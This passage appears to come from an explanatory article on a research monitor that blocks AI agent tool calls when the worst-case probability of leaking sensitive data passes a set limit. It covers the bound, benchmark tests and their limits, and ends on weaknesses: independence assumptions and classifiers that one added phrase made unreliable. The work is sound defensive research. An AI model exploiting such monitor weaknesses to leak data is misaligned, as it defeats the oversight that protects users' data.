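If all the events were independent, the chance would be 27.2%. A policy that blocks at 30% would allow the file under that assumption but block it under the worst case. Assuming independence is risky because tools tend to repeat their mistakes. If a redaction tool misses a name once, running it again on the same file may not help.

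The exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of facts, so the researchers use an approximation that considers facts in pairs. They prove that it never underestimates the worst-case risk. The monitor may therefore block more calls than necessary, but if the supplied probabilities are correct, it never allows a call whose worst-case risk is above the limit.

They tested this on recorded runs from two agent benchmarks, at risk limits of 20%, 50% and 80%. The method blocked every run whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit, as the proof guarantees. At least 98% of the runs it blocked were above the limit, so the approximation was also accurate. On one benchmark, a method that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of the runs above the limit. Average decision times were 0.2 and 0.3 seconds.

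These tests check the calculation, not whether it prevents real leaks. The researchers generated the classifier probabilities and redaction failure rates at random, and left out runs with more than 12 input facts and rules because the exact answer would have taken too long to compute. The correct answer in each test was itself a calculated worst case.

A company would estimate a tool's failure rate from tests. If a redaction tool made no mistakes in 100 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The company would also have to describe how each tool passes sensitive data from input to output, which is difficult when an agent writes its own scripts.

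Long runs are also a problem because the worst-case risk adds up. If an agent combines 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 100%, and the monitor blocks the result whatever limit the company has set. If the errors were independent, the risk would be about 64%. Knowing how the errors are related can give a tighter bound, but someone has to supply that knowledge.

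The method also assumes that attackers can't affect how often the tools fail. The researchers suggest using classifiers only on trusted input, or using classifiers that resist manipulation, and leave it to others to check whether a given tool qualifies. This assumption is the hardest to justify for an agent that reads untrusted content, because one added phrase made most of the judges in Ray's test much less reliable.
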